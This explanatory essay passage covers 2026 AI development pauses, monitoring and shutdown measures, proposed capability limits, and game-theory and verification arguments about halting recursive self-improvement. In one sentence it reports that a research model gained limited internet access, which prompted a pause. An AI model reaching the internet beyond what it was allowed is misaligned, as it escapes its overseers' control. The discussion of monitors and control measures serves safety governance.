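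On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. By 11 September, OpenAI had released Astra with stronger safeguards.

When OpenAI first reached a threshold that called for a halt, the result was a delay of weeks and new precautions. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was also rewriting its whole framework at the time, and that the new monitoring used about 20% extra computing power. The Critical threshold for self-improvement also calls for a halt, so OpenAI might well treat it similarly. The August pause still set OpenAI back, and few people would have predicted it a year earlier.

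A second pause followed within weeks, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the precautions the company has since adopted. Training now runs without an internet connection, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has got online. People can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

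During the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, even if nothing has gone wrong. The company's long-term aim is a full safety case, a detailed argument from evidence like those the nuclear and aviation industries use. OpenAI admits that AI models are harder to assess this rigorously because each level of capability brings new complexity.

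Anthropic didn't join the August pause. According to Axios, it said its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for one. On 30 November, however, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026). If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, six weeks of progress now equals about three months of progress before. The delay is meaningful only if the time goes into safety work, and other kinds of research can continue in the meantime.

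### A ceiling on capability

In late November, OpenAI's leaders proposed industry-wide limits. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Jakub Pachocki's plan to use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the common metric. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that the proposal came just as many people in the industry had been alarmed by a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a report on AI speeding up AI research.

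Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, followed on 30 November. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show they have adequate safeguards before each step up. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They also reject the common view that good alignment would be enough to make AI safe.

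Perplexity can be read as the number of equally likely options a model has for the next word. It is 2 if the model gives two words equal probability, and 1 if it always predicts the correct word with certainty. 凤凰网 gives OpenAI's figures as 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.73 for an unreleased model. Perplexity can't be below 1, so these are presumably logarithms. If they are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the unreleased model.

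More than half of that fall came in 2026. On OpenAI's chart, the region from 0.68 to 0.70 has only a question mark, and Pachocki said he didn't know what abilities would appear there or whether anyone was testing for them. This is a good argument for a general measure like perplexity, because a limit on it could take effect before a dangerous new ability appeared, even if nobody had predicted that ability.

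Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, because a company at the limit could keep its text prediction the same, spend ten times as much on training the model to complete long tasks, and make it far more capable without breaking the rule. OpenAI's August pause was in reinforcement learning, so a limit that encouraged more of it would be badly aimed. Perplexity might work better as one of several measures.

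A limit on capability would apply equally whether people or AI directed the research, so it could slow both paths without determining which one a company is on. The Beijing statement, by contrast, would keep people involved but set no limit on capability.

### When starting first is a Prisoner's Dilemma

Altman and Brockman wrote in their proposal that OpenAI had lost real ground to competitors because of the September pause, and that it often had to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed the same standards. Conitzer uses a simple game to show why this matters.

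Two companies each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting is worth 1 to the company that does it. Each process that starts also does an expected amount of damage, *r*, to both companies. Suppose that *r* is 0.75 and the damage adds up, so two processes do 1.5. The table shows the result for company A:

| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| A holds back | −0.75 | 0 |

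This is a Prisoner's Dilemma: whatever B does, A is better off by 0.25 if it starts, and the same is true for B. So both start, and each gets −0.5 instead of the 0 it would have had if neither had started.

When damage adds up, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma only if the risk, *r*, is between 0.5 and 1. If *r* is 0.25, both companies start and each gains 0.5, so there is no dilemma. If *r* is 1.5, starting does a company more harm than good, so neither should start even if the other does.

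The damage might not add up. If self-improving AI either always ends in catastrophe or never does, a second process makes things no worse. With *r* at 1.5, company A then faces these results:

| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A holds back | −1.5 | 0 |

Now A should do the same as B, whether B holds back or starts. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. Conitzer compares it to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other may as well light some too, but both would be much better off if neither did. He thinks they could both end up lighting candles out of habit, because they used to light only tiny ones.

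Conitzer suspects that the truth lies between these two extremes. The middle column below shows what happens if a second process adds half as much damage as the first:

| Damage from one process (*r*) | Second process adds as much again | Second adds half as much | Second adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Both gain by starting | Both gain by starting | Both gain by starting |
| 0.75 | Prisoner's Dilemma | Prisoner's Dilemma | Both gain by starting |
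| 1.5 | Neither should start | Stag Hunt | Stag Hunt |
| 3 | Neither should start | Neither should start | Stag Hunt |

In a Stag Hunt, each company wants to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. Assume the damage is the same whether one company starts or both do. With *r* at 1.5, A should hold back if it thinks the chance that B will start is below a third. With *r* at 10, that threshold rises to 90%. The argument that a rival will start anyway therefore gets weaker as the danger grows.

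In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A gains 0.25 by starting even if it is certain that B will hold back, so an agreement needs a penalty larger than 0.25.

Real companies may also disagree about the risk. Suppose B thinks that *r* is only 0.25 and starts. If A thinks that *r* is 1.5 but that a second process adds no further risk, it should start too, even though it expects a terrible result. One optimistic company can therefore lead all the others to start, so evidence that convinces that company of the risk might do more good than a promise from A.

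The game also assumes a clear starting point. Conitzer accepts that there may not be one, since companies can hand over research gradually, but says that people could create one by defining a red line. The thresholds in the companies' frameworks are attempts to define such a line, although each company has set its own.

### Checking that everyone has stopped

In their essay for Anthropic, Favaro and Clark say that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that they expect Anthropic would do so if other leading developers verifiably did the same. They say this would require several well-funded laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to agree to stop under the same conditions. Each would need to be able to check that the others had stopped. The agreement would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends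 it and who settles disputes. OpenAI made all of those decisions itself for its own pauses in 2026.

The hardest part of an agreement to stop is checking that everyone has stopped. Favaro and Clark point out that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that its inputs have many other uses. The chips used to answer customers' questions during the day could train a secret model at night. Companies would also have a strong reason to cheat, because one that kept going while others stopped might take the lead.

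Inspectors might not need to catch every violation. If they could reliably detect a company using more than 5% of its chips for forbidden training, a run that normally took 100 days on all of the chips would take 2,000 days in secret. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a penalty of 1 would deter cheating if inspectors caught more than one cheat in four. Small experiments are harder to police because they need few chips. A company could therefore keep improving its algorithms during a pause and use all the improvements once the pause ended.

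*Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023) proposes national and international limits that would stop anyone from building superhuman general AI, with security features in the hardware to verify compliance. Countries have verified limits on other complex technologies before. Favaro and Clark cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, but they add that such verification systems took decades to build and that there won't be that much time with AI.

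A company could pause alone immediately, but Favaro and Clark think this would accomplish much less, because it would change who is ahead without giving everyone else time to decide what to do. That is probably true of a long pause. OpenAI's short pauses were still useful, though, because the company used them to fix particular weaknesses before continuing, which didn't require anyone else to stop.

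### The case against slowing down

Altman and Brockman used to be more sceptical about limits. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), they and Sutskever argued that trying to stop superintelligence would be risky and difficult. They expected enormous benefits, falling costs and a growing number of developers, and thought a ban would require something like global surveillance, which might not work anyway.

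If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today will need only about 11,000 in two years. A pause among a few companies with huge data centres is much easier to police than a permanent ban on something thousands of organisations can afford. Falling costs are therefore still a strong argument for a temporary pause while few companies can reach the frontier, and they make a permanent limit harder to defend.

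Another worry is that a slowdown would benefit whoever ignored it. If a careful company is six months ahead of a reckless one and stops for six months, it loses its whole lead. Favaro and Clark share this worry and think such a slowdown could leave everyone less safe. This risk is a good reason not to stop alone for long, but it is also a reason for careful companies to want an agreement that binds the others.

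If AI would lead to a cure for a disease, each month of delay would also mean that more patients die. But a pause in building stronger models wouldn't stop people from using the ones they have. Favaro and Clark expect major changes even if capabilities froze at their mid-2026 level. In its first weeks of work on important software systems, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious security flaws, faster than people could fix them.

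Some people oppose a slowdown because they don't think the danger is close. Mowshowitz notes that many remain sceptical of the shorter forecasts. In Conitzer's game, these people think *r* is low, and if they are right, a pause gives up real benefits for little added safety. Their position depends on the evidence about the risk, and Conitzer thinks nobody yet understands that risk well enough to call self-improvement safe.

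A pause could also make later progress more abrupt. If companies stop training stronger models for two years but their stock of chips keeps doubling every year, they will have four times as much computing power when they start again. The first new model could then improve on its predecessor by much more than usual. An agreement could reduce this problem by limiting chips as well, or by letting capability rise in small steps with a check at each one, as Altman and Brockman propose.
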